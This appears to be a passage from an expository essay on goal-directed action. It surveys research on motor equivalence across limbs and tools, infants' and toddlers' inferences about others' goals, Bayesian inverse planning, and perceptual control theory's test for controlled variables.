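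Other parts of her behaviour do depend on stored information. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a smaller digger wasp that keeps several nests at once and supplies each growing larva with caterpillars over several days. She first visits a nest without bringing a caterpillar. The Baerendses used plaster nests so they could change the number of caterpillars inside, and found that what the wasp met on this visit determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day and on the next. If she is relying on memory, changes they made after the visit shouldn't matter. Keijzer reports that she can remember the state of several nests from a single inspection of each. The same species went back into its burrow up to twenty times when Baerends kept moving its caterpillar.

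## The same action performed with another limb or tool

Macfarlane's rats used the same four legs whether they swam or waded, but people can also switch to a different limb. Someone who has never practised can write a legible name in wet sand with a foot. Researchers call this ability to achieve the same goal with different muscles, joints or limbs *motor equivalence*. The American psychologist Karl Lashley described it in 1933, and the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein showed why it is hard to explain.

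Bernstein asked how the nervous system settles on one of the many possible ways to make a movement. A jointed arm lying flat on a table, with two 30-centimetre segments and a pen at the end, can reach a point 30 centimetres to the right of the shoulder and 30 centimetres in front of it in two ways. The upper segment can point right and the lower one forward, or the upper segment can point forward and the lower one right. If the arm also has a wrist, infinitely many combinations of joint angles will put the pen on the point. A human arm has more joints than this, and several muscles act on each of them.

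Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002 that the nervous system doesn't need to fix every detail of a movement. On their theory, it keeps estimating what the body is doing and mostly corrects the errors that threaten the task. If the elbow drifts but the pen stays on its line, the drift can go uncorrected. A person's movements therefore vary a little each time, even with the same hand, and switching to a foot is an extreme case of this variation.

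### Handwriting without the hand

According to *Action Observation and Effector Independency* (Betti, Deceuninck and colleagues, 2019), researchers who think the brain stores actions in a form that any limb can use usually cite two sets of handwriting samples, by P. A. Merton (1972) and Marc Raibert (1977). Raibert wrote "Able was I ere I saw Elba" with his right hand, with his right arm while his wrist was immobilised, with his left hand, with the pen between his teeth and with the pen taped to his foot. The letters he wrote with his foot are bigger and shakier, but all five lines look like the work of one person.

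One good sample is enough to show that a writer's style doesn't depend entirely on the muscles of the writing hand. A few samples can't establish how often style carries over to another limb or how close the resemblance usually is, and readers who already know that one man wrote every line may overestimate the resemblance. A fairer test would mix samples written by foot from many writers and ask judges to match each one to its writer's ordinary handwriting.

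The samples also don't show what the writer's brain stored. He may have stored the path of the pen as a pattern of action and reproduced it with a different limb. Or he may have remembered what his handwriting looks like, watched the line as it formed and steered it towards that appearance, in which case he carried over a representation of the wanted outcome. Having him write blindfolded would help to distinguish between these explanations.

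Rijntjes, Dettmers and colleagues (1999), in *A Blueprint for Movement*, looked for the stored pattern in the brain. People signed their names with the index finger of their dominant hand and with the big toe on the same side while a scanner measured their brain activity. Signing with either one activated parts of the cortex involved in planning movements of the dominant hand. Rijntjes and his colleagues concluded that the brain stores a signature in the areas for the limb that usually writes it, and that it can also use those areas when signing with the foot.

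Betti and colleagues found something similar in people who only watched an action. They stimulated participants' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured the response in two hand muscles while the participants watched an actress grasp a stick with her hand, foot, mouth, elbow or knee. They conclude that watching a grasp tends to activate the observer's hand muscles even when the actress uses another body part, with some exceptions.

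A brain area that is active for both finger and toe movements may not contain a code the two share. A scanner measures the combined activity of many nerve cells, so separate cells for the finger and the toe could lie side by side. The Transmitter's *single neuron recordings zoom into blurry map of human motor cortex* describes much finer recordings from people with brain implants, in which Deo and his colleagues found signals relating to the whole body at every site they sampled along one strip of the motor cortex. Because signals for different body parts are so mixed, overlap in a scan is weak evidence that two limbs use the same code.

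In *Functional Anatomy of Writing with the Dominant Hand*, Horovitz, Gallea and colleagues (2013) tried to separate writing from movement in general. Thirteen right-handed people wrote "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", drew zigzags and tapped, using the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. Some areas in the left frontal and parietal cortex and in the cerebellum were more active for writing than for tapping, whichever limb was used, and did not show the same increase for zigzags. The participants had no visual input while they wrote, so this activity is less likely to reflect only a comparison of the letters with a remembered picture. But they wrote in block capitals and the researchers did not measure the writing produced, so the study can't link the shared activity to personal style.

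More recent work attributes writing to a wider set of brain areas instead of a single store of letters. *The Neuroscience Behind Writing* (2025) includes a study of 20 people that gives the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, a role in both retrieving abstract programs for letters and turning them into commands. *Neural and motor mechanisms of handwriting* (2026) describes a network that includes much of the motor system.

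### Why the foot is a better test than the other hand

If someone's left hand moves much like the right, the brain may have one plan that suits any limb, or a plan made for one hand may pass to the other through the rich connections between the areas that control them. The hands have also worked together since infancy, so practice could explain the similarity. Practice could also explain why people grasp with a tool much as they do with their fingers, because a hand holds the tool. Umberto Castiello found that people open their mouths wider for bigger pieces of cheese, as they do their fingers, but this too could come from practice, because people normally pick up food with their fingers before taking it with their mouths.

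The foot has no comparable connection with the hand, and most people never pick anything up with it. Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the right hand with the right foot in *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?* Fourteen people reached out and touched a block 30 times with each. The twelve who could part their toes also grasped blocks 5, 10 and 15 millimetres wide, between finger and thumb or between the first two toes. Cameras tracked a small light on each digit.

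| Measure | Hand | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching: time to top speed | 0.31 s | 0.32 s |
| Reaching: whole movement | 1.05 s | 1.16 s |
| Grasping: time to top speed | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |
| Grasping: whole movement | 1.09 s | 1.58 s |
| Grasping: widest opening | 60 mm | 43 mm |
| Grasping: extra opening for each extra millimetre of block | 0.81 mm | 0.30 mm |
| Grasping: when the opening was widest | 52% of the way through | 72% of the way through |

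The hand and foot took the same time to reach top speed. The group was small, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, but Liu and colleagues also calculated how well each hypothesis fitted the data, and "no difference" fitted about three times as well as "a difference". The foot took longer only while it was slowing down. Earlier experiments suggest that people plan the first part of a reach before it starts and use sight and touch to guide the rest. In some, unexpectedly changing the resistance to a moving hand made the whole movement take longer but barely affected the phase in which the hand sped up. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plan doesn't depend on the limb, though control of the approach may.

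The toes also opened wider for wider blocks, but much less than the fingers did. They had little room to adjust, because participants could spread their toes only about 45 millimetres and came close to that for every block. The researchers discarded 20 per cent of the foot trials, mostly because of clumsy grasps and lost tracking, compared with 4.5 per cent of the hand trials. Anatomy and lack of practice may explain these differences, or the brain may control the two limbs differently, but the experiment doesn't show which.

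A rival theory holds that the similarities come from mechanics. The brain sets the lengths at which muscles begin to contract, and the course of the movement follows from the mechanics of the body and its surroundings, without being planned. Any limb that starts and ends at rest has to speed up and then slow down, so similar speed curves needn't come from a shared plan. This explains the general shape of the curves better than it explains why an arm and a much heavier leg both took a third of a second to reach top speed, though that match might simply come from a preferred pace for the task. The grasping result seems stronger evidence of a shared plan, because people often aim their feet at stairs and pedals but hardly ever shape their toes to fit an object.

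### A program that keeps letters apart from limbs

Gilet, Diard and Bessière (2011), in *Bayesian Action–Perception Computational Model*, built a program in which the separation is explicit. Four adults wrote 22 letters 40 times each on a digital tablet. For each letter and writer, the program learned the pen's usual position and speed at up to 16 landmarks along the path, and stored nothing about the letter that refers to an arm. The landmarks are the start, the end, any sharp corners and the points where the line is exactly horizontal or vertical.

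To write an *a* in one person's style, the program draws a set of landmarks at random from what it has learned about that person's *a*. It then joins them with the path that needs the least acceleration. A separate part, the *effector model*, turns each point on the path into joint angles. For an arm with segments of length l₁ and l₂ and a pen at position (x, y), measured from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle θ such that

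cos θ = (x² + y² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2 l₁ l₂)

If each segment is 30 centimetres long and the pen is 30 centimetres across and 30 centimetres forward, the right-hand side is 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The effector model repeats this calculation for every point along the letter and calculates how fast the joints have to move.

Gilet and colleagues then had the program write with a simulated arm, a real robot arm and a three-wheeled robot that carried a pen over large sheets of paper. The wheeled robot has no elbow, so its effector model converts the path into wheel speeds. All three wrote legible letters without further training on letters, and all three reproduced one man's habit of finishing an *n* with a sharp peak. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye. They could have scored it with the same program, which can also identify who wrote a letter and picked the right one of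 the four people 79.5 per cent of the time.

Gilet and colleagues could also make the program bypass its store of letters. Without the store, it copied any line it was given, including unfamiliar symbols. With the store, it copied letters in a different handwriting from the original writer's and replaced unfamiliar symbols with the most similar letter in the store. The researchers suggest looking for this effect in people, perhaps by asking adults to copy letters from a foreign alphabet. If people showed the same difference, that would be better evidence of stored letters than a brain scan, because it would show that the store affects what they write.

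The program shows that a system can represent letters separately from limbs and that this produces a recognisable style, but not that brains work this way. Gilet and colleagues assumed the separation because of motor equivalence and built it in, whereas some engineers train a neural network on robots with different bodies and then see what it has learned. Gilet and colleagues also warn against treating separate parts of their program as separate areas of the brain.

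### Pliers that work backwards

Someone who writes an *a* with their foot moves the pen along roughly the same path as they would with their hand. In 2008, Maria Alessandra Umiltà, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained monkeys to pick up food with two kinds of pliers. With the normal kind, the monkey opened its hand and then closed it to grip the food. With the reverse kind, it had to do the opposite, closing its hand to open the tips and then opening its hand to grip.

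Nerve cells in the motor cortex that fired when a monkey grasped with its bare hand also fired when it used either kind of pliers. Neuroanthropology's *Tools, mirrors and the expandable body* (2008) quotes a news report that the same cells fired in the same order each time. Those cells can't have been following a fixed sequence of hand movements, because the reverse pliers required the opposite sequence. Umiltà and her colleagues concluded that the motor areas are organised around goals.

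Other recordings support the same conclusion. *Grasping actions and social interaction* (2015) reviews work on F5, an area of the monkey's frontal cortex. Many cells there fire when the monkey grasps something with its right hand, its left hand or its mouth, but not when it makes similar finger movements to scratch itself. The neighbouring area F1 is more involved in carrying out movements.

However, the tips of both pliers open and then close around the food, as fingers and jaws do. The cells might represent getting the food, or they might represent the opening and closing of whatever grips it. Scratching is only weak evidence against the second reading, because scratching fingers don't close on an object. A better test would be to have a monkey spear its food with a fork. If the same cells fired in the same way, neither the movement of the hand nor the movement of the tip could explain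 their firing.

The monkeys also needed training. Even if their goal carried over from hand to pliers, they had to learn which hand movement closes the tips. Hershberger's chicks had a similar difficulty, and most failed to master their reversed alley.

### Skills that stay with one limb

People who lose the use of their writing hand have to retrain, although a writer who already has the path of every letter should need only a good effector model for the other hand. Occupational therapists have them trace letters. In *Effect of Peripheral Sensory Electrical Stimulation Combined With Handwriting Practice* (2025), adults traced characters with the non-dominant hand for 15 minutes a day over five days, and writing quality improved in the group that also had electrical stimulation of the nerves.

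Practice may tie a skill to the limb that learned it, as well as tuning the translation from path to muscles. Around 2000, Okihide Hikosaka's laboratory reported that monkeys that had just learned to press buttons in a certain order with one hand could do it fairly well with the other. After long practice, their performance dropped much more when they changed hands. Liu and colleagues cite a related finding that when people practised an awkward grasp, it became less sensitive to visual illusions in the right hand but not in the left.

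*Ipsilateral transfer of motor skill from upper to lower limb* (2025) fits this pattern, though it tested only the early stage. After people practised 480 movements with an arm, the leg on the same side responded faster too. The researchers suggest that the skill spread because, after so little practice, it was not yet tied to the arm. They would need to train another group for much longer to confirm that.

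In the scans by Horovitz and colleagues, writing with the right hand produced extra activity that no other combination of limb and task matched. Effort is an unlikely explanation, because this was one of the easiest tasks. Part of the left striatum became active at the start of every task, but stayed active only during right-hand writing. Their more striking evidence comes from patients with *writer's cramp*, who lose the ability to write with their dominant hand but can still use it for other things and can still write with another limb. Since they still know how to form letters and have general use of the hand, they have lost either something that connects the two or a skill specific to writing with that hand.

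The brain may encode some features of an action separately for each hand. *Decoding Effector‐Specific Parametric Grip‐Force Anticipation From fMRI‐Data* (2025) describes a program trained to predict from a brain scan how hard a person was about to squeeze with one hand. The program failed when tested on the other hand, even with very lenient statistics. Brain scans could miss a shared code, so this doesn't prove that none exists, but one would expect force to be specific to a limb because it is closely tied to muscle control.

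The task probably matters as well. *Effector selection precedes movement specification* (2025) uses the effects of repeating a movement to argue that people choose a limb before they specify what it will do. This would make it unlikely that they first form a plan that isn't specific to any limb. The paper suggests that people may plan a path independently of the limb when the path's shape matters, as in handwriting or moving around an obstacle, but not for a simple reach to a point. The question remains unsettled, because the paper also cites experiments that found plans shared between limbs even for simple reaches and key presses.

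Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, compared what people notice about their own movements when they guide the same reach with a joystick or by leaning their whole body. The experimenters sometimes distorted the path participants saw. When correcting for the distortion also helped participants reach the target, they noticed it about equally well with either method. In those trials, they seem to have monitored something closer to the path of the reach than to the muscles that produced it.

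### Pattern, goal or model

An abstract pattern can carry over to another limb or tool, but a stored sequence of muscle contractions can't, because a leg has different muscles and the reverse pliers need the opposite movement. The table separates what the body does from what happens at the *working end*, meaning the pen, the fingertips or the tips of a tool.

| Change of method | Movement of the body | Path of the working end | Outcome |
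|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with a foot | Different | Much the same, but bigger | Same |
| Picking up food with reverse pliers | Reversed | Same | Same |
| Spearing food with a fork (not tested here) | Different | Different | Same |

In handwriting, it may be impossible to tell a pattern from a goal, because the path of the pen is the outcome the writer wants, such as a signature on paper. The two can be distinguished when the path is only a means, as in getting food. In that case, the evidence from the monkeys' cells favours the goal but doesn't rule out a pattern of opening and closing.

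The internal models involved in these experiments are models of the body. The experiments do not test a model of the surroundings, because the layout of the paper, the blocks and the food stayed the same. The wheeled robot had to replace the effector model's rule for how far an elbow has to bend, and the monkeys needed a new rule for the reverse pliers. An agent that changes limbs can therefore keep its goal or its abstract pattern, but it has to change one of its internal models.

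## People judging the goals of other people and devices

People infer goals from each other's actions all the time, so they must be adding assumptions that can't be drawn from behaviour alone. Psychologists have studied how early in life people start making these inferences and what kinds of things they make them about. They have less often checked whether the inferences are correct.

### Toddlers and a failed attempt

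Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects that his laboratory had made, so none could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell of two wooden cubes on a tight-fitting tube, which came apart if someone pulled hard. Another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it.

Ten of the children saw an adult succeed with each object, and another ten saw him fail three times with each. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then the other, then the first again, and his stick missed the button to the left, to the right and then above. He didn't say what he was doing or look disappointed. A third group saw him handle the objects aimlessly for the same length of time, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

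| What the children saw | Acts completed, out of five |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 1.2 |
| Aimless handling | 1.0 |
| Failed attempts | 4.0 |
| Successful acts | 3.8 |

Children who had seen only failures completed the acts about as quickly as those who had seen successes (five seconds on average, compared with four). They could have copied the adult's movements instead, since nine of the ten children who saw aimless handling copied at least one of his pointless actions, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

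The children may have pulled the dumbbell apart without thinking about the adult's goal, because the adult's movements showed them where to hold it and which way to pull. In a second experiment, with 60 more children, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a machine for half of them. The machine had two mechanical arms whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, moved outwards and slipped off as the adult's fingers had. Children watched the person and the machine with equal attention, but 60 per cent pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the person fail, compared with 10 per cent after seeing the machine fail.

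Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not things, in terms of goals. The experiment didn't include a machine that succeeded, so we can't tell whether the children saw no goal in the machine's movements or were just less inclined to copy a machine. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human. *The pupil collaboration* (Sirois, Brisson and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work and reports that later researchers got similar results with an orangutan puppet. In the studies it cites, 15-month-olds completed failed acts but 12-month-olds didn't.

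Meltzoff also distinguished the goal of an act from an intention in someone's mind. A child may see that a person is pulling on the dumbbell to get it apart without supposing that a mental state causes the pulling. Meltzoff's results are compatible with children seeing only the goal or also attributing an intention.

Strictly speaking, the children were also wrong about the adult, whose real goal was to look as if he were trying to pull the dumbbell apart. The experiment therefore measures how children interpret behaviour, not how accurately they detect goals.

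### Hands, rods and a self-propelled box

Younger infants can't complete an action to show what they have understood, so researchers measure how long they look at events. Infants tend to lose interest in an event that repeats and look longer when something new or unexpected happens. Looking time is a crude measure, and Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) describe in *The violation of expectation paradigm* how researchers have supplemented it with recordings of brain activity and other behaviour.

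Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, showed infants a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The toys were then swapped, so the person had to reach left for the ball and right for the bear. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached left for the ball than when the person reached right for the bear. The swap separates the toy from its location, much as Tolman's plus-shaped maze separated a place from a turn.

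Nine-month-olds did not respond this way when a rod about the size of the person's arm touched the toy, and neither did six-month-olds when a mechanical object with digits closed around it. Woodward's infants seemed to treat a hand differently from a device that did much the same thing.

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, found the opposite with a different device. Five-month-olds watched a box move by itself towards one of two objects, and looked longer when it later approached the other one. Luo and Baillargeon took this as evidence that infants attribute goals to anything with the right features from the start, rather than learning about goals from people and gradually extending the idea to other things.

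Self-propulsion can't be the whole explanation, though it is the obvious difference between the box and the rod. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several experiments in which simple self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal to an object. Infants also seem to need evidence of a choice. When the box had only one object to approach and a second appeared later, infants didn't look longer if the box went to the new one.

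A change of method can also be evidence of a goal. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When they removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the small circle kept jumping than if it took the direct path. Sirois and colleagues also describe a study in which six-month-olds watched a person push an object with the back of her hand. The infants attributed a goal to this unfamiliar action only if they had further cues, such as seeing the person reach the same end in different ways. Six-month-olds may therefore already treat reaching the same end by different routes as evidence of a goal, as William James did.

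These results are evidence about the infants rather than the devices they watched. The experimenters decided in advance where the box would go, so any knowledge of where the objects stood was theirs, and the box could have been empty. If a second box had contained a camera, a computer and a map of the stage, and had moved in exactly the same way, the infants would have had no reason to look at it differently. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that infants from 6.5 months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot. We can't tell from the infants' responses whether the robot was planning its movements or replaying a recording. Infants' responses to Woodward's rod also don't show that the rod lacked a goal, although we have other reasons to think it did.

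Researchers also face this problem when they study infants. They infer from an infant's pattern of looking that the infant has an internal model of other agents' goals, but a simpler mechanism might produce the same pattern. Sirois and colleagues mention a computer program that learned which events usually follow which. Its simulated gaze moved to the end of an action in advance, as infants' gaze does, although nobody had given the program a concept of a goal.

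The findings are less secure than they once seemed. Other laboratories have found Woodward's effect with pointing, poking and lifting, and with nonhuman agents. But Sirois and colleagues repeated one of her experiments with 30 nine-month-olds and added the two combinations she had left out: the old toy in its old place and a new toy in a new place. How long the infants looked depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy it reached for. The researchers also recorded the infants' pupil size, which can increase in response to an unexpected event. Seven teams analysed those recordings, each with its own method. Two found no significant effects, and the other five disagreed about which effects there were. In a separate study by several laboratories, infants' eye movements anticipated the path of an action and not its goal.

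In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies, including unpublished ones, and found that infants respond both to what looks new and to what is new in meaning. A change in the hand's path looks new, while a change of toy is arguably new in meaning, so the two kinds of novelty can compete, and a small experiment may find a response to one or the other.

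Some researchers want a comparison between deliberate and accidental actions before they accept that infants understand goals. One such experiment contrasted an adult who was unwilling to hand over a toy with one who was unable to. Nine-month-olds reacted differently to the two cases, even though they didn't get the toy in either. This is better evidence than how long infants look at swapped toys, because only the adult's apparent goal differed.

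### Touching a lamp with the forehead

An observer judging someone's goal should also notice when that person had no choice of method. Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this with 14-month-olds in 2002. An adult bent over and switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it after she had pretended to be cold and was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. JoVE's *Using Your Head*, a guide from a video journal of scientific methods, gives the results for 27 infants. When they later had the lamp to themselves, 69 per cent of those who had seen free hands touched it with their heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen occupied hands.

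Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. If the adult could have used her hands and didn't, there must be some advantage in using the head, so the infant tries it. If her hands were busy, her method was the best she could manage, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy it.

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants lean on their hands when they bend forward, and the adult did so only when her hands were free. On their account, seeing an action activates an infant's own movements for that action only if the adult's posture matches one the infant can adopt. Infants then copy the action if they have also seen that it has an effect, such as lighting a lamp. To test this, the researchers varied the adult's posture separately from whether her hands were free. Contrary to what rational imitation predicts, infants seldom copied an adult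 who held her empty hands in the air, but often copied one who had a ball in each hand.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that these results have other explanations. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested a rival account with 58 infants. They suspected that infants pay less attention to what an adult does with her head when she is tightly wrapped in a blanket, because the sight is so strange.

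| Condition | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, after infants had spent the warm-up with her dressed that way | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with two bright smiling faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

The first two rows repeat the 2002 result almost exactly. In the third, the adult's hands were as busy as before and her posture still didn't match the infants', so neither earlier account predicts so much copying. The last row is inconclusive because it doesn't differ significantly from either of the first two.

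Beisert and colleagues say that their findings rule out rational imitation, which seems too strong a claim for groups of 14 and 15 infants. During the warm-up, the wrapped adult had also spent about five minutes playing ball without her hands, first by kicking it and then with a parent's help. Some infants may have learned that not using hands was part of the game, which would be a reason to copy her.

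Other evidence is mixed. In a different task, with no blanket to distract them, 12-month-olds were more likely to copy an adult's unusual action if she had chosen it freely than if a barrier had forced it on her. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) found that infants could remember and copy the head touch, but found no sign of rational inference. At least one other laboratory has replicated the original difference between free and occupied hands, but whether infants reason about the adult's options remains unresolved.

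### Inverse planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do, while an observer starts with what someone did and works back to the goal. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing an action is proportional to

P(action | goal) × P(goal)

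The first term is how likely someone with that goal would be to take the action, and the second is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything.

Suppose the woman on her way from work reaches a corner where turning left would get her home four minutes sooner and turning right would get her to the pharmacy two minutes sooner. From past evenings, an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is going home and a 20 per cent chance that she is going to the pharmacy. The observer also assumes that she usually takes the quicker way, and does so more reliably when it saves more time. A common rule sets the odds of her taking the quicker turn at e^(βt) to 1, where t is the minutes saved and β measures how much she cares about time. If β is 0.5, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 that she turns left if she is going home, and about 2.7 to 1 that she turns right if she is going to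 the pharmacy.

She turns right.

| | Home | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the turn | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of turning right with this goal | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Probability after the turn | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.242, gives the last row. One turn has made the pharmacy more likely than home. If she faces the same choice at the next corner and turns right again, the probability of the pharmacy rises to about 0.90.

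If roadworks had closed the left turn, she would have turned right whichever goal she had, so both entries in the second row would become 1 and the probabilities would stay at 0.80 and 0.20. An action forced by circumstances gives no information about what the person prefers. Gergely and colleagues attributed this reasoning to infants.

The calculation assumes that she tends to take the quicker way. If she reliably took the slower way to whatever she wanted, the same right turn would raise the probability that she was going home from 0.80 to about 0.93. Watching her can't show which assumption is right, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

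People can use a similar calculation to estimate how much someone wants a goal, because people accept more effort or danger for things they value more. *Dangerous Ground* tested whether 32 infants aged 13 months infer how much an agent wants a goal from the danger it accepts. The experimenters varied how far an animated agent would fall if its action failed, but kept its movements the same. The experimenters concluded that infants are sensitive to the danger in other agents' plans.

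Baker and colleagues showed adults an animated figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked places, and asked how likely each place was to be its goal. The answers closely matched the probabilities from inverse planning. This is good evidence about how people infer goals in such a setting, but it doesn't show that either people or inverse planning would be right about real behaviour. The figure was simulated and the researchers supplied the list of possible goals, whereas an observer in real life has to think of a possible goal before judging how likely it is.

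### Keeping a knot over a dot

Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, tested how accurately people could identify a real person's goal when the researchers knew what it was. Their 32-second video showed two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one of two rubber bands that were knotted together. The pens stretched the bands and drew lines as they moved. The demonstrator, on the right, had told the volunteer, on the left, to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board, but viewers didn't hear this instruction. Whenever the demonstrator moved his pen, the volunteer had to move the other way to hold the knot in place. By the end, the volunteer's pen had left a tangle of lines that looked a little like two kangaroos boxing.

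In the first study, 102 people watched the video and wrote down what they thought the volunteer had been told to do. None got it right. Many thought the instruction was to draw something, perhaps a horse or a map of Crete, and others thought it was to copy the demonstrator or do the opposite. In the second study, an online survey whose introduction mentioned the knot, 26 (13 per cent) of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Willett and colleagues call this failure to identify the instruction *control blindness*.

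They then tested whether people were looking in the wrong place. They told 40 people to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five in the first group and four in the second identified the instruction. Willett and colleagues conclude that inattention doesn't explain the effect. However, on a scale from 0 to 10, the knot group rated how much of the time they had watched the knot at only 4.8 on average, and they had spent nearly as much time watching the pen. Telling them to watch the knot shifted their attention but didn't keep it there, so this was a fairly weak test.

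Viewers struggled partly because they didn't think of the right answer. When the researchers suggested it and played the video again, 75 per cent of people in the first study and 68 per cent in the second rated it as likely to be correct. In terms of Bayes' rule, most viewers had given the true goal no probability because it hadn't occurred to them. Giving viewers a list of options may not help, though. Willett and colleagues cite two earlier studies of tracking movements in which most viewers chose wrongly even from a list. Wayne Hershberger, who had trained chicks in the looking-glass alley, worked on one of those studies.

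We can't conclude from this that people are usually wrong about each other's goals, because the setting was misleading. People with pens at a whiteboard are normally writing or drawing. Warren Mansell, who led the research, drew conclusions from it for policies on smoking, obesity and gambling. In the University of Manchester press release *Study reveals how little we know about each other's intentions*, he argued that these behaviours may be side effects of people's attempts to control something else, such as their social confidence. That may be true, but the rubber band video isn't evidence for it.

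### How the drawing becomes a side effect

Willett and colleagues based the study on *perceptual control theory*, which the American control engineer William Powers and his colleagues began developing in the 1950s. In this theory, intentional behaviour means keeping something one perceives at a chosen value. For example, someone taking a shower turns the tap to keep the water comfortably warm while neighbours in the same building use hot water. The temperature is the *controlled variable*, the comfortable level is its *reference*, and anything else that would change the temperature is a *disturbance*. The person adjusts the tap in response to the neighbours' water use, so the adjustments may look complicated even though the goal is simple.

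Willett and colleagues wrote a program to replace the volunteer. It treats left–right and up–down movements separately and uses the same rule for each. If the dot is at zero, and d and v are the positions of the demonstrator's pen and the volunteer's pen, the knot's position is

k = v + d

At each step, the program compares k with its reference, r, and changes v by a small fraction, s, of the remaining correction:

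new v = v + s × (G × (r − k) − v)

The number G, the *gain*, determines how strongly the program reacts to an error. Suppose r is 0, G is 20 and the demonstrator moves his pen 10 centimetres to the right and holds it there. The program stops changing v when v = −20k. Putting this into the first equation gives k = 10/21, so the knot ends up about half a centimetre from the dot and the volunteer's pen about 9.5 centimetres to the left. If the demonstrator slowly traces a shape, the program traces a slightly smaller one that is reversed both left to right and top to bottom. Nothing in the program refers to a shape, and its only information about the demonstrator's pen comes through the knot.

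When Willett and colleagues gave their program the demonstrator's movements from the video, the program's pen movements accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the real volunteer's, and it drew nearly the same kangaroos. The fit improved when they set the reference position for the knot slightly to one side of the dot. The volunteer was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to them to be over the dot when it was a little to the left.

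The program shows that a person could produce the drawing without intending to draw, but it doesn't rule out goals other than keeping the knot still. Someone told to "do the opposite of the demonstrator" would also keep v close to −d, and a program written to do that would probably fit the video almost as well. Willett and colleagues knew the volunteer's instruction, so they were right to count that answer as wrong, but a viewer with only the video had little evidence against it.

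### Testing for a controlled variable

To distinguish such goals, an observer has to interfere. Powers set out a procedure for this in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Applied to the rubber bands, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the person is controlling, such as the distance from the knot to the dot.
2. Disturb it, for example by moving the demonstrator's pen 10 centimetres.
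3. Work out what the disturbance would do if nobody were controlling the variable. With the volunteer's pen still, the equation above says that the knot would move 10 centimetres.
4. Measure what it actually does. If the knot moves 10 centimetres, the guess was wrong. If it moves only half a centimetre, something is opposing the disturbance, and the observer should check that it is the volunteer's pen.
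5. Block the means of control by holding the volunteer's pen still, or by hiding the knot from the volunteer. The knot should now move with the disturbance.

The procedure would quickly rule out drawing kangaroos as the volunteer's goal. If someone jogged the volunteer's elbow and spoiled a line, the volunteer would correct only the knot, whereas a person trying to draw kangaroos would correct the drawing.

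Moving the demonstrator's pen would not easily rule out "do the opposite of the demonstrator", because it disturbs the positions of both the pen and the knot. The observer needs to disturb only one of them, such as by pushing the knot with a fingertip while the demonstrator's pen stays still. A volunteer who is controlling the knot will pull it back, and one who is mirroring the demonstrator will do nothing. The observer still has to think of both possibilities first, which most of Willett's viewers did not do.

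The test can also miss a goal that the agent is failing to achieve. In Hershberger's reversed alley, an observer would have found nothing keeping the chicks close to their food, although they were trying to reach it. The fifth step can miss a goal too, if the agent has a second way to achieve it. If the observer holds the volunteer's pen, the volunteer might push the knot back into place with a free hand, and the observer could wrongly conclude that the volunteer was not controlling it.

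Some things resist disturbances without having goals. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when someone nudges it. The fourth and fifth steps help the observer recognise such cases. Here, the observer will find only gravity and the shape of the bowl, and nothing that detects where the marble is.

Someone who is pretending may pass the test for a goal they don't have if the disturbances are too gentle. The adult in Meltzoff's experiment kept pulling at the dumbbell as if he wanted it apart. An observer could have loosened the joint until the slightest tug would separate the cubes. A person who wanted the dumbbell apart would have been pleased, but the adult was trying to fail and would have had to find another way to do it.

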